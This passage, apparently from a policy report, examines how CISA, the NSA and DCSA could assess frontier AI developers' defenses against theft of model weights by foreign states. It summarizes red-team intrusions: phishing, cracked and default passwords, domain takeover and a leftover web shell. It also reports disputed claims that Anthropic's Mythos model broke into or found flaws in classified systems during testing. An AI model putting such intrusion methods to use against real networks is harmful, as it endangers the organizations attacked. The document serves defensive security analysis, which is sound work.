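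CISA's *Cyber Infrastructure Survey* groups its controls under management, staff, protective controls, incident response and dependencies. If an adviser covers 80 controls in four hours, they have an average of three minutes for each. That is enough time to ask whether administrators use multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), but not to check every account. The result therefore depends heavily on what the staff know and remember.

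Scanning doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but it covers less. CISA's *Cyber Hygiene Services* limits it to internet-accessible systems with fixed public addresses of the older IPv4 type. The scanner looks for known flaws and weak settings. According to CISA's *Free Cybersecurity Services and Tools*, scanning starts within 72 hours of the paperwork, and the first report arrives within two weeks. A storage cluster that holds model weights should have no public address, so the scan would miss it, and a clean report on the company's website and login pages wouldn't show whether the cluster is secure.

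CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals* lists recommended practices that CISA chose by three tests. Each practice had to reduce the risk from "commonly observed, cross-sector threats", be clear enough to act on, and be affordable for small and medium-sized organizations. A hardware cap on outgoing data or a network enclave for weights would fail the affordability test, even though it might be useful to a frontier developer.

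CISA said that the first version of its Cybersecurity Performance Goals did not yet explicitly address AI and that the agency had no plans to audit companies against the goals. CISA trained people to carry out assessments but did not officially certify assessors. Version 2.0 came out on December 11, 2025, and remains voluntary, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Cybersecurity Performance Goals 2.0 for Critical Infrastructure*. It adds a component on governance, meaning who in the organization is responsible for security, but CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals 2.0 for Critical Infrastructure* still presents the goals as a baseline of foundational practices. Meeting them all would be a reasonable start toward SL2.

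### CISA's red team against a federal agency

The red team is CISA's most demanding service, and CISA warns that its availability is limited. The best published evidence of the team's skill is SILENTSHIELD, an exercise it ran for about eight months in 2023 against a large federal civilian agency (CISA, 2024). For the first five months, the testers imitated a sophisticated state attacker without warning the agency's defenders. They spent the other three working with the defenders on what had gone wrong.

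The testers got in through a web server with a known flaw that the agency had left unpatched for three months. They found an encoded password for a privileged account in old backup files on a connected server and cracked it with a common word list. They then captured a second password from an account that the agency's security scanner used. This gave them complete control of one section of the network, a group of servers running the Solaris operating system.

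The testers could not cross from there to the agency's Windows computers, so they sent deceptive emails to staff who regularly dealt with the public. One employee was deceived. The testers used that person's computer to find a password file that a former employee had left on an open shared drive. Two of the accounts in it had passwords more than eight years old. The testers later stole an administrator's login session and took over the domain, the system that controls accounts across the Windows network. They also reached an outside organization's computer through the domain's links with other agencies.

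The agency's security operations center, the team that watches for intrusions, did not detect the campaign as a whole. Its software had quarantined several of the testers' tools, but staff did not always review the alerts. System administrators spent weeks investigating odd behavior on the Solaris servers without telling the center. The defenders did not monitor one kind of network traffic because they believed a parent organization was doing so. A developer that rents computers from a cloud provider could easily make the same mistake about its provider.

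A bug in one of the testers' tools sent 8 gigabytes across the network in a single afternoon, and the agency's monitoring failed to flag it. If the transfer took five hours, it averaged about 0.44 megabytes a second. At that rate, stealing a terabyte of weights would take 26 days.

The simulated state attacker was still much weaker than a real top-tier service. The testers used known methods, and the published account describes no bribed employees, planted hardware or tapped cables. The undetected phase was closer in length to an OC3 operation than to a year-long OC4 one. The testers could legally act without notice because their target was a federal agency. A private company has to ask for the exercise, so some of its managers will know it is coming.

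### Tests at companies and utilities

The 2023 result might reflect one agency's carelessness more than the testers' ability. CISA also tested two critical infrastructure organizations simultaneously. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the testers used similar methods against both and took control of both networks. Both organizations had requested the tests, according to *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026).

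The first organization, in the government services sector, never noticed the testers. They entered through a web application that still used its default password, then read the security staff's email to see whether anyone had spotted them. Staff missed real alerts among thousands of false ones, and when they did review some real ones, they could not work out who owned the affected system and marked the alerts as false.

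The second, a water utility, isolated three compromised computers within 2, 10 and 20 minutes, according to *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) from WaterISAC, the water sector's group for sharing security information. The testers had to continue by assuming that an attacker had already gained a foothold. They then found a password stored in plain text, took over the domain, and reached every employee's cloud mailbox, but the defenders stopped them from reaching the utility's control network.

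Alert defenders can force this red team to change its approach, as the utility's quick response did, but the final result shows how much an attacker can still do after an early setback. Neither organization had restricted the cloud accounts used by software rather than people. AI developers also run training jobs and data transfers under such accounts, so this finding could matter to them.

Earlier tests support the same conclusion. In a 2022 exercise, CISA found that an organization with a "mature cyber posture" detected nothing, even when the testers tried to trigger a response, though multifactor authentication did keep them out of one sensitive system. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a test that another organization had requested. The testers got in through a web shell, a hidden program for controlling a server remotely. It was left over from another firm's earlier security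 assessment, according to WaterISAC's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024). Because an outside assessor can leave behind a way in for thieves, a frontier developer should ask what testers will install and who will remove it.

### An imagined visit to an AI data center

Suppose a frontier developer rents a data center with thousands of accelerators. A storage cluster holds the weights of its best model, researchers connect from an office in another state, and contractors replace failed parts every day. As in the earlier example, a researcher has forgotten about a copy of the weights, this time in a cloud account. The developer asks CISA for every service it offers.

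A CISA protective security adviser can make useful findings, such as a loading gate that stays open during shift changes or two power lines that run through the same substation. The adviser can also check the lock on the room where replacement accelerators are stored, but can't tell whether someone altered the accelerators' firmware before delivery.

Next, the scanner finds a missing patch on the gateway that researchers use to connect from outside, but it cannot scan the storage cluster. The cybersecurity adviser spends an afternoon with the company's staff, who accurately describe their backups, passwords and incident plan but don't mention the copy because they have forgotten it.

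The red team has the best chance of finding the forgotten weights. At the government services organization, it found cloud keys with no expiration date in employees' home directories. A similar key at the developer might open the cloud account that holds the weights, if the agreed scope includes that account. If the testers reach the program that schedules training jobs, however, they may need a company engineer to explain what an attacker could do with it.

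Matching these services to RAND's categories takes some judgment. The ratings below assume that the company lets the red team into its office networks, cloud accounts and cluster, but not its suppliers' systems.

| RAND category | Site survey | Internet scan | Cyber survey and performance goals | Red team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Compromising credentials | No | No | Partly | Fully |
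| Undermining the access control system | No | No | No | Partly |
| Bypassing security altogether | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| AI-specific attacks | No | No | No | No |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | No | No | No | No |
| Physical access | Partly | No | No | No |
| Supply chain | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Human intelligence | No | No | No | No |

The red team gets the only "Fully" rating because CISA's testers have tricked staff, cracked passwords, used exposed ones and turned limited access into full control. It gets "Partly" for unauthorized code because a state may hold many undisclosed flaws, and the published exercises relied on known ones. The testers can examine supplier links from the company's side but can't inspect a chip factory. The site survey covers intruders at the fence but would be little help against a tiny device inside a replacement part.

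Three categories get "No" in every column, and they contain 13 of RAND's 38 attack vectors. An AI specialist on the red team could improve the result for AI-specific attacks. Different assessors would have to evaluate defenses against wiretaps, leaked signals and recruited employees.

### What a favorable report is worth

The company could easily misread a good result. The site survey's scores compare the data center with similar facilities that have completed the survey, so scoring above most of them might mean only that the others have worse lighting and fewer guards. An executive who sees a green dashboard with the Department of Homeland Security's name on it might reasonably conclude that the government thinks the weights are safe, even though the adviser has made no such judgment.

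CISA's advisers could reduce this risk with little effort by stating in one sentence of each report which attacker they considered. For the imagined data center, they might write: "This survey covered intruders and loss of power, and did not consider theft of model weights by a foreign intelligence service." The company would then also know what to ask another assessor.

However, the red-team results make a strong case for helping companies with basic security. CISA's testers succeeded with default passwords, readable files and unpatched servers, and a state could use the same openings without using any undisclosed flaws. During SILENTSHIELD, an unknown outsider also exploited the flaw that the testers had used to enter the agency. RAND's advice to get the lower security levels working first applies even to companies aiming for SL5.

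A data center's perimeter security helps prevent theft as well as disruption. Many of the physical attacks RAND describes are harder to carry out if guards check vehicles and contractors properly. CISA's survey of power supplies helps protect the company's operations more than its secrets. A developer could sensibly use CISA to assess the perimeter and power supplies, and hire someone else to examine the cluster.

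CISA can also bring companies and agencies together. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, a model that found serious flaws in nearly every operating system during testing, it briefed CISA and NIST, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos*. Former CISA director Jen Easterly argued that the agency "could play a critical coordinating role" in helping infrastructure owners prepare for powerful hacking models. On the same subject, former White House cyber official Jake Braun warned that meetings are usually a waste of time without staff to turn them into policy. The same contacts could help a developer report an attempted theft, but they would not show whether its defenses work.

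CISA has limited capacity to provide these services. It has lost nearly a third of its workforce, according to the Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026). The administration's fiscal year 2027 budget request would remove 71 field advisers and cut penetration testing by about 60 percent, or potentially 240 assessments, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Those figures imply roughly 400 assessments a year now. Gottumukkala (2026), then CISA's acting director, told Congress that a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security would also delay security assessments. A frontier developer asking for months of the red team's time would be competing with water utilities that can't afford to hire their own testers.

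### A proposal for a CISA role

A Georgetown University student proposed a larger role for CISA in *Supporting Security of Large AI Models Against Theft* (2023), a memo for a class on cyber operations. The student argued that companies will spend too little on protecting their models because much of the harm from theft falls on other people. A thief might also use the model in a country where the company never expected to sell it, so the theft would barely affect profits. Companies may also prefer to keep a break-in quiet.

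The memo has four main recommendations:

- CISA should study how attackers could use large models against infrastructure, and help compile cases of model theft and sabotage.
- It should employ protective security advisers with experience of AI model security or the AI supply chain, or set up a dedicated task force.
- It should bring AI developers into its programs for sharing threat information and security tools, and change the rules if those rules keep developers out.
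- It should work with NIST on security methods such as hardware that limits data flow, which CISA and other agencies could then require of federal bodies that hold large models.

The first recommendation fits CISA's existing work best, because the agency already collects reports of attacks on infrastructure. Records of attempted thefts would help every assessor, but studying what criminals might do with a stolen model does little to prevent the theft.

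Advisers who know AI would be a clear improvement over the imagined visit. There are so few frontier developers that three or four advisers could get to know them all. They could spot an obviously exposed cluster and tell a company which specialists to call, but they could not judge SL5 defenses on their own. A task force could bring together the specialists for that work, though CISA would have to recruit or borrow most of them.

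Sharing information is clearly useful, and Anthropic's briefing shows that at least one developer will talk to CISA. For weight theft, the more valuable information would have to go from the government to the company, and much of it is classified. CISA could pass on warnings that intelligence agencies had cleared for release, but it would depend on those agencies for the details an assessor needs to imitate a particular foreign intelligence service.

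The student's suggestion about hardware limits came about three years before the bandwidth cap in the draft SL5 standard. Its weakness is that the mandate would apply to federal agencies, while the most valuable weights belong to private companies. NIST has since begun writing guidance on AI data centers, so a separate CISA effort would now be less useful than testing that guidance at real sites.

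The student had doubts too, and wrote that the memo was rushed and that CISA was perhaps the wrong agency. The student suggested that the NSA, the FBI or Congress might be a better audience unless the government treats AI developers as critical infrastructure. In a footnote, the student raised the idea that developers of the largest models could be placed in the information technology sector, one of the government's 16 critical infrastructure sectors, but acknowledged that the legal and political prospects were unclear.

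That designation might give CISA a stronger reason to spend scarce red-team time on AI developers. Developers could still refuse to open their systems, because CISA's assessments are voluntary even for critical infrastructure owners. CISA would also have the same advisers and tests until it received funding for new ones.

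## The NSA: a center told to help AI companies

The Georgetown student who proposed a larger role for CISA wondered whether the NSA would suit the job better. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, breaks into foreign networks and protects the US government's classified systems. It has carried out the kind of operation frontier developers fear, so it should be good at judging whether a defense would stop one. Its AI Security Center would bring this knowledge to AI companies. Congress and the White House have both told the center to help protect AI from theft by foreign states. As of early November 2026, there was no public sign that the center had assessed a frontier developer's defenses.

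### How the center got its mandate

Gen. Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the center in September 2023. He wanted to ensure that foreign actors "can't steal America's innovative AI capabilities", according to Breaking Defense's *NSA chief announces new AI Security Center*. But the center was mainly meant to serve the government and its suppliers. Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023) quotes him on the adoption of AI within "our national security systems and our defense industrial base". The defense industrial base is the private companies that supply the US military.

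The center's web page, NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, uses the name the center took in autumn 2026 and still lists those two groups. The page defines AI security broadly enough to include model theft. Theft from a developer that sold only to the public would therefore fall within the center's subject, but it is unclear whether that developer would be one of its clients.

In June 2025, members of Congress proposed giving the center a more specific job. The *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025) would have the center write an "AI Security Playbook" for defending the most dangerous AI systems against theft. The bill defines theft to include taking weights, architectures or core insights through hacking, insiders, leaked signals or a public interface. The NSA would work with a federally funded research center that has already studied how to protect models from states, a description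 that fits RAND. Congress had not passed the bill as of January 2026.

In December 2025 Congress enacted a shorter provision on the same subject in the annual defense act, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025). It gives the center an added legal duty to provide guidance on preventing theft by states.

| | Playbook bill | Section 6601 |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves covered | States and other well-resourced actors | States |
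| Contact with developers | Review company documents, interview experts, visit AI facilities | Voluntary collaboration, if the NSA director chooses |
| Government's own role | Identify security levels that would need its substantial involvement | Not addressed |
| Deadline | Progress report after 90 days, final report after 270 | None |
| Publication | A public version, with an optional classified annex | Unclassified or classified |

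Of the provisions dropped from the bill, the visits would have done the most to teach the NSA how to assess AI companies. Staff who toured several developers' data centers and questioned their engineers would have learned much of what an assessor needs to know about machine-learning infrastructure. Section 6601 still allows the NSA to arrange such visits but doesn't require them. If the new law had kept the bill's deadline, the final report would have been due in mid-September 2026.

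On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the NSA another AI task, this time concerning models that are good at hacking. The order directs national security agencies to develop classified methods for recognizing when a model's hacking skill deserves closer scrutiny, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and the order rules out any licensing requirement. It also set up a clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws, which the Treasury, the NSA and CISA coordinate, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*. Trump had canceled an earlier signing hours before it was due, after last-minute lobbying by technology executives, according to The Record's *NSA selects new leads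 for cyber posts*.

This testing measures what a model could do to other people's networks. A White House official said the resulting program would examine whether models can find vulnerabilities and penetrate external networks, according to The Yeshiva World's *AI OVERSIGHT*. A developer could submit a model for every test while leaving its weights on a badly protected server. The results are still relevant to theft, because foreign intelligence services will especially want a model that excels at hacking. Early access might also involve running the model in a government-controlled environment, which would create another copy to guard.

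### What NSPM-11 lets agencies offer

The instruction to help companies directly came three days later, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Section 4(c) gave the defense and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence, and the NSA director, acting through the AI Security Center, 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" private companies. The partnerships are meant to help secure the most advanced American AI, including against distillation. The section lists six things they "may" include.

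| Offer | What it could add to an assessment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat intelligence | Knowledge of which services want the weights and how they work | Much of it is classified |
| Joint AI red-team exercises | Testers who can imitate a state | The phrase may mean coaxing harmful answers out of a model |
| Help with vetting staff | Checks against government files that companies can't see | Slow, if it works like a security clearance |
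| Joint security research that companies can't do alone | Tests for hard problems such as tampered accelerators | Results may take years |
| Better physical and cyber security for data centers | Staff who know how to secure buildings and networks | Helping to improve a site is not the same as judging it |
| Technical support like that for military suppliers | Filtering and scanning of ordinary company networks | Suits known attacks best |

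The red-team exercise would come closest to a security assessment if its goal were to steal a weight file. The memorandum does not define red-team exercises, so a company should settle the goal in writing before agreeing to one.

The White House also made the work subject to available money and gave companies no right to demand any of it. Four parts of the government share the task and must coordinate only "when practicable", so the Energy Department and the NSA could contact the same developer in the same month with different forms and different ideas about what to protect.

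Section 5(f) of the memorandum may matter as much to assessors. It tells the defense secretary, acting through the NSA director, and the director of national intelligence to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security, including ways to verify that "high-security AI systems" meet their requirements. The draft SL5 standard lacks this kind of method. But the NSA's version is for government systems, and some or all of it may be classified.

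### No public guidance or partnerships

The 120 days ended on October 3, 2026. The NSA's list of news releases from September 8 to November 4 includes no partnership with a frontier developer and no guidance on protecting weights from states. The closest entry is October 20 guidance from the center, CISA, the Commerce Department's AI testing center and others on preparing for incidents during AI training and evaluation. The guidance shows that the center is paying attention to how developers build models, but incident response concerns what a company does after something has gone wrong.

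Neither gap proves the NSA has done nothing. Section 4(c) does not require agencies to announce a partnership, and a developer would have good reasons to keep quiet about one. Section 6601 set no date for its guidance, and the October deadline applied to the partnerships and to the memorandum's own strategy and testing methods. The NSA may also have shared the guidance at a classified level with a few companies.

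The secrecy limits who can rely on the work. A cleared security chief may have learned something valuable from an NSA briefing, but a customer, an insurer or a member of Congress without access to the briefing cannot distinguish that chief's company from one that never responded to the NSA.

### What military suppliers get today

The offer of support "similar to that given to Defense Industrial Base partners" is the easiest to judge because the NSA already supports those partners. Its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which also houses the AI Security Center, works with military suppliers, and the NSA's mission statement puts the defense industrial base at the center of its cybersecurity work.

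The NSA offers suppliers several free services. One blocks known malicious internet addresses when a company's computers look them up. Another scans the company's internet-facing systems and reports weaknesses. The NSA has also offered automated penetration tests, in which software tries known routes through a network, and it shares threat intelligence that isn't public.

If a thief sent a developer's employee a deceptive email linking to a server that other hackers used last month, the filter would probably block the link. But a top-tier intelligence service can set up a new server for a single operation, and its address would not be on any blocklist. The thief could also go through a legitimate website that the employee visits every day. The filter would not help if the thief recruited a technician, because there would be no address to block.

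These services are therefore suited to defending against attackers up to about OC3, and against OC4 groups whose tools and servers the NSA has already identified. They help a small manufacturer of aircraft parts that can't afford a security team. Frontier developers would gain less because they can buy similar filters and scanners, though they can't buy the NSA's unpublished threat intelligence.

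A developer with a military contract may already qualify for all of this as a supplier. As worded, the memorandum would extend similar help to developers without such a contract, and agencies could choose to give more. Nothing public indicates that agencies have designed a version of this help for training clusters.

### What the agency knows from breaking in

The NSA's own hackers know far more than these services use. The agency's elite hacking unit, called Tailored Access Operations (TAO) until 2016, broke into the hardest targets in the world. In a public talk in January 2016, Rob Joyce, who then led TAO, said his people succeeded by learning a network better than its designers and defenders knew it. He said they often had easier ways in than undisclosed flaws. The draft SL5 standard acknowledges Joyce, a former NSA cybersecurity director.

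His account fits the example of the forgotten weights. The developer's staff describe the network they meant to build. An assessor trained to map networks as a patient attacker does would begin by looking for differences between that description and the network that exists.

The NSA also has long experience with the older parts of the SL5 requirements. It certifies equipment that is protected against leaking signals, and it lets agencies protect classified traffic with two layers of commercial encryption. Its staff would be familiar with the draft's rule about encryptors from different manufacturers.

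It is unclear whether these people would work with AI companies. Gen. Joshua Rudd, who became director in 2026, has reconstituted TAO and plans the agency's largest reorganization in at least a decade, according to Prensa Libre's *NSA prepara su mayor reestructuración interna en al menos una década*. The plan creates five new organizations, for AI, China, cybersecurity, combat support and global intelligence. TAO would get a significantly larger budget and answer to the head of global intelligence. The AI Security Center is currently part of the collaboration center, on the cybersecurity side of the agency, so an expert who advises developers would probably have a different boss from an expert who breaks into foreign data centers.

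In 2016 the NSA merged its offensive specialists with its network defenders, and critics complained of more bureaucracy and slower operations, according to Kommersant's *Американская разведслужба станет интеллектуальнее*, which draws on Washington Post reporting. A company can't see how well the two groups share knowledge now. It could ask whether anyone on the proposed assessment team has run operations against a defended network, though the NSA might decline to answer.

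### Evidence that it understands AI companies

The center's web page advertises "decades-long" expertise and exceptional technical talent, but the agency's staffing is classified, so outsiders have to judge from what it has published. In 2024 the center and its partners advised organizations that run AI systems made by others to isolate the storage of weights and harden the interfaces used to access them. The advice is sound, but it was for users of finished models, whose systems are much simpler than a cluster on which hundreds of researchers train new ones. In May 2025 the NSA announced guidance on securing the data used to train and operate AI, and a May 2026 release covered the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to software tools.

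The most detailed public evidence is the joint advisory on distillation that the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued on September 8, 2026. The agencies said six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, as Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports. They also accused Moonshot of distilling 18 models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

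Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists several warning signs, including accounts that run around the clock without the pauses of a human user, new subscriptions that hit their limits almost immediately, and groups of accounts that behave alike. The agencies suggest that providers vary their answers, limit how much of a model's reasoning they reveal, or quietly switch suspicious accounts to a weaker model. They also want developers and cloud companies to share the addresses and timing patterns they observe, since one campaign may spread its requests across several providers.

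All of this concerns people who use the service through its normal interface. The advisory shows that the agencies can gather evidence about Chinese AI companies, work together, and publish details that developers can act on. These abilities would help an assessor imitate the right attacker, but they do not show that the NSA can assess the defenses around the weights.

The NSA may learn more by using the models. In late August 2026 its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models", but he did not say which companies were taking part in the voluntary testing program (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). If the NSA only sent questions to a company's server, it would learn how a model behaves. If it ran a model on its own hardware, its engineers would have to load the weights, spread them across chips and keep the system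 working, which is closer to what an assessor needs to know. But running one finished model would teach them little about how researchers handle hundreds of unfinished ones. CAISI has its own testing agreements with developers, so companies may see the NSA's requests as duplication.

### The Mythos claim

One story seems to count against the agency's defensive skill. At a Senate hearing on June 11, 2026, Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, said that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. On June 23 the Associated Press published a narrower account, which appeared in the Winnipeg Free Press as *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

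The two versions describe different events. Finding a vulnerability means identifying a weakness, while breaking in means using it to reach something valuable. Warner's version came to look more authoritative as it spread. A summary accompanying a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* (2026), presented the words as the NSA chief's own, although Warner said them in public.

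Neither account, not even the stronger one, describes what access the testers gave the model, which systems they included, or whether defenders were watching. Classified networks are normally isolated from the internet, so the model may have started with inside access that a foreign intelligence service would first have to gain. The result therefore can't be used to grade the NSA.

Even the AP's version would mean that weaknesses had survived in classified networks, which get more protection than most companies can afford. It also suggests that assessors could cheaply improve any assessment by having a capable model search the developer's systems for flaws before the human testers begin. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists and executives told the government that Mythos models are good at such work but "not uniquely good", so assessors may not need a Mythos model.

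The NSA's testers might not be able to get access either. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 during a supply chain dispute with Anthropic, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (2026). Anthropic had also raised concerns about how the military would use its AI. A developer in such a dispute might hesitate to be one of the "willing" companies, however good the NSA's testers are.

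### The agency's own losses

Some of the NSA's worst losses came through people it trusted. TechTarget's *What is the NSA and how does it work?* recounts that in 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor's employee, gave secret documents to journalists. TAO had to change the code names of its programs and rewrite its tools. In August 2016 the FBI arrested another contractor, Harold Martin, who had been taking classified material home for about two decades. Investigators seized roughly 50 terabytes of data from him, the size of fifty copies of the one-terabyte model in the earlier examples. A cap on outgoing network traffic would not have stopped him from carrying out drives and papers.

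Also in August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that experts widely attribute to the NSA. The government has never explained publicly how the group got them. North Korean hackers used one of those tools in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals in May 2017.

An agency that lost its most closely guarded software should be cautious about certifying that a company won't lose its weights. The NSA may also have learned things from these failures that no one else knows, such as how a trusted employee behaves in the years before anyone notices the theft. That knowledge could help AI developers, who rely on trusted researchers with broad access. But Martin kept taking material for three years after Snowden gave the agency good reason to watch its insiders. The NSA's experience may be more useful for designing tests of a company's defenses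 than for guaranteeing that those defenses will work.

The losses also affect where an assessment report should be stored. If the NSA keeps a copy, the developer's security depends on the NSA's contractors as well as its own. The developer could ask to keep the full report on its premises and let the agency take away only general findings.

### What it can tell people without clearances

Useful intelligence often comes with rules about who may hear it. Suppose the NSA learns from an intercepted message that a foreign service can get into a certain brand of network switch, and that a developer uses this brand. Only someone at the company with a security clearance can hear the full details, and only in an approved room. That executive can then tell the network team to replace the switches but may not be able to explain why. Engineers in the middle of a training run will want to know whether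 the replacement can wait.

The NSA can reduce this problem by writing a version that omits the source, as it often does. On October 8, 2026, it joined the FBI and others in publishing an advisory on Chinese government-linked hackers who steal sensitive data, to help organizations at risk defend themselves. In the switch example, the public version might state only that the switch model is unsafe and should be removed within a week. A company could act on that, but it couldn't use it to check whether the same service could use another route.

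Classification would hamper an assessment more than it hampers a warning. The engineers who run the cluster can best confirm a finding, but many of them are not American citizens, as Thiergart pointed out. If the testers imitate a classified method, they may be unable to show those engineers how they got in. The company would then fix the specific weakness the testers named without understanding what made the attack possible.

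Clearing more staff would help but would be slow. Most developers would do better with a small cleared group that includes at least one senior infrastructure engineer, so that somebody in the secret briefing understands the scheduler and the storage system. Companies that send only executives and lawyers will learn less. Before agreeing to any exercise, the developer should also find out which results it can share with its own engineers, because they can't fix problems they aren't allowed to read about.

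### An adviser that also spies

The NSA would advise developers, but it also collects intelligence, so its interests can conflict with theirs. Frontier developers hold the conversations of millions of customers, including many abroad, whom the NSA may lawfully target more freely than Americans. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 indicated that the NSA and its British counterpart had copied traffic from the links between Google's data centers overseas. Google sped up encryption of those links that year. It is now a frontier developer, and staff who remember the episode might be wary of giving the NSA a map of its network.

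Software flaws create a second conflict. An NSA tester might find that the developer's network uses a product with a flaw that the agency exploits abroad. Telling the developer would protect the weights but might end a valuable source of intelligence once the manufacturer fixed the product. The government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose such flaws, in which officials weigh the value to spies against the risk to everyone else. A developer paying a private tester would expect to hear about every flaw the tester found.

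The NSA is also a customer of AI companies, and its parent department can punish suppliers. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) notes that NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. A company might worry that candid answers to a security adviser could reach the officials who decide on its contracts. Section 4(c) does not set out what the agencies may do with information they learn in a partnership.

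But the government also has strong reasons to want these companies' secrets protected. The NSA gains nothing if China gets the weights, and it can probably get lawful access to most American models by buying or testing them. The NSA and the developer both want to prevent theft, but their interests differ on customer data and undisclosed flaws. A written agreement can address those differences by naming the systems testers may enter, barring them from customer data, and setting a deadline for deleting what they copied.

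A more cautious developer could let NSA specialists plan the attack and have its own cleared staff carry it out, so that no NSA employee would log into a live system. The company would need testers skilled enough to follow the plan. The NSA's experts would also have to judge the result from the staff's account, so they might miss anything the staff missed, such as a forgotten server.

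## Inspectors of defense contractors and nuclear weapons laboratories

Some government staff already judge whether private organizations can keep secrets from foreign intelligence services. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) inspects companies that hold classified information, and the Pentagon has built a certification program for its suppliers' computer networks. The Energy Department stages mock attacks on the sites that design and build nuclear weapons. Staff in these programs have long experience examining private operators' defenses and telling them what to fix, though the programs were not designed for AI developers.

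### What DCSA examines

A company that wants classified work needs a facility clearance from DCSA, which belongs to the Defense Department. The company must then follow a federal manual on who may see classified material, how to store it and what to report. DCSA covers an estimated 90 to 95 percent of the government's classified contracts and oversees more than 12,500 facilities, according to *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress.

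Industrial security representatives review the site and its paperwork, and information system specialists check the computers that process classified data. They normally inspect sites that hold classified material every 12 months and most others every 18 months. One representative can review a small office with no classified material in a day, while a large site needs a team and more time. The inspectors give the company a rating and a deadline for fixing any problems. If the company can't or won't comply, DCSA, unlike CISA's advisers, can take away its clearance and with it the classified contracts.

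At the end of September 2025, DCSA had 1,032 weaknesses on its books that companies had not yet fixed.

| Type of weakness | Open cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Security procedures | 231 | 22% |
| Training and briefings | 204 | 20% |
| Deciding who may see classified information | 162 | 16% |
| Reporting to the government | 137 | 13% |
| Security of information systems | 111 | 11% |
| Everything else | 187 | 18% |

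The table shows that most of the faults inspectors find are in how companies organize and document their security. Only about one case in nine concerned computers, but many cleared sites have no classified computers, so this doesn't show that contractors' systems are in good order. For model weights, the inspectors would be most useful for questions such as who has access, who approved it, and whether anyone withdrew it when a researcher changed teams.

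DCSA also knows a good deal about attackers, because contractors report suspicious contacts to it. In 2023 it reviewed thousands of incidents that likely involved foreign attempts to get classified information or technology, and software was among the three most targeted categories. Its counterintelligence agents work from the same regional offices as the inspectors, so they could tell a developer what a recruitment attempt looks like, a subject that CISA's services don't cover. The agency also examines whether foreign owners could influence a contractor. Several frontier developers have taken money from Gulf state funds, and an assessor might want to know what access those investors get.

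A cleared company must also run an insider threat program, meant to catch employees who misuse their access. In a May letter to contractors, DCSA (2026) restated the minimum standards and said it would assess compliance. But in half of GAO's 12 focus groups with DCSA's regional staff, participants said that many of these programs don't work. Some companies have the documents but no plan for carrying them out. One inspector recalled a five-person company saying that its program consisted of employees looking at each other. A frontier developer could write a much better program document, but an inspector would still have to check whether anyone follows it.

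### Too few inspectors

DCSA had 479 industrial security staff in fiscal year 2025, including 329 in the field, or one for every 38 facilities. They completed 4,634 reviews that year, enough to cover a little over a third of the facilities. In fiscal year 2023, the agency completed about a third of its required reviews. Officials told GAO that they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more weaknesses for every year a review is late.

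DCSA asked the Pentagon in 2023 for money to fix this. Its preferred option would have added 436 inspectors, specialists and managers. By September 2025 the Pentagon office responsible had adopted none of the options, saying that DCSA had not tied its request closely enough to policy requirements. DCSA gained 76 staff in 2025, though more than half went to headquarters.

The agency's other response was to inspect sites remotely. A center with 11 civil servants and 47 contractors oversees roughly 5,000 sites that keep no classified material, or about 86 per person. Participants in all 12 focus groups criticized the center. Inspectors in eight groups said that visits were critical, and one estimated that 90 percent of problems are found only through visits. Inspectors in six groups were also concerned that companies' self-inspections were inadequate, and some suspected companies of filling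 in the forms without doing the inspections.

DCSA's backlog wouldn't necessarily delay an AI inspection, because a handful of frontier developers would add almost nothing to its list of 12,500 facilities and it inspects sites with critical technology first. But DCSA is short of specialists who review computers, because they already look after some 5,500 classified systems. Of the 436 posts it wanted, 164 were for these specialists. DCSA can't staff its present work, so it would probably struggle to train any of them in accelerators and cluster software.

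### The Pentagon's certification of suppliers

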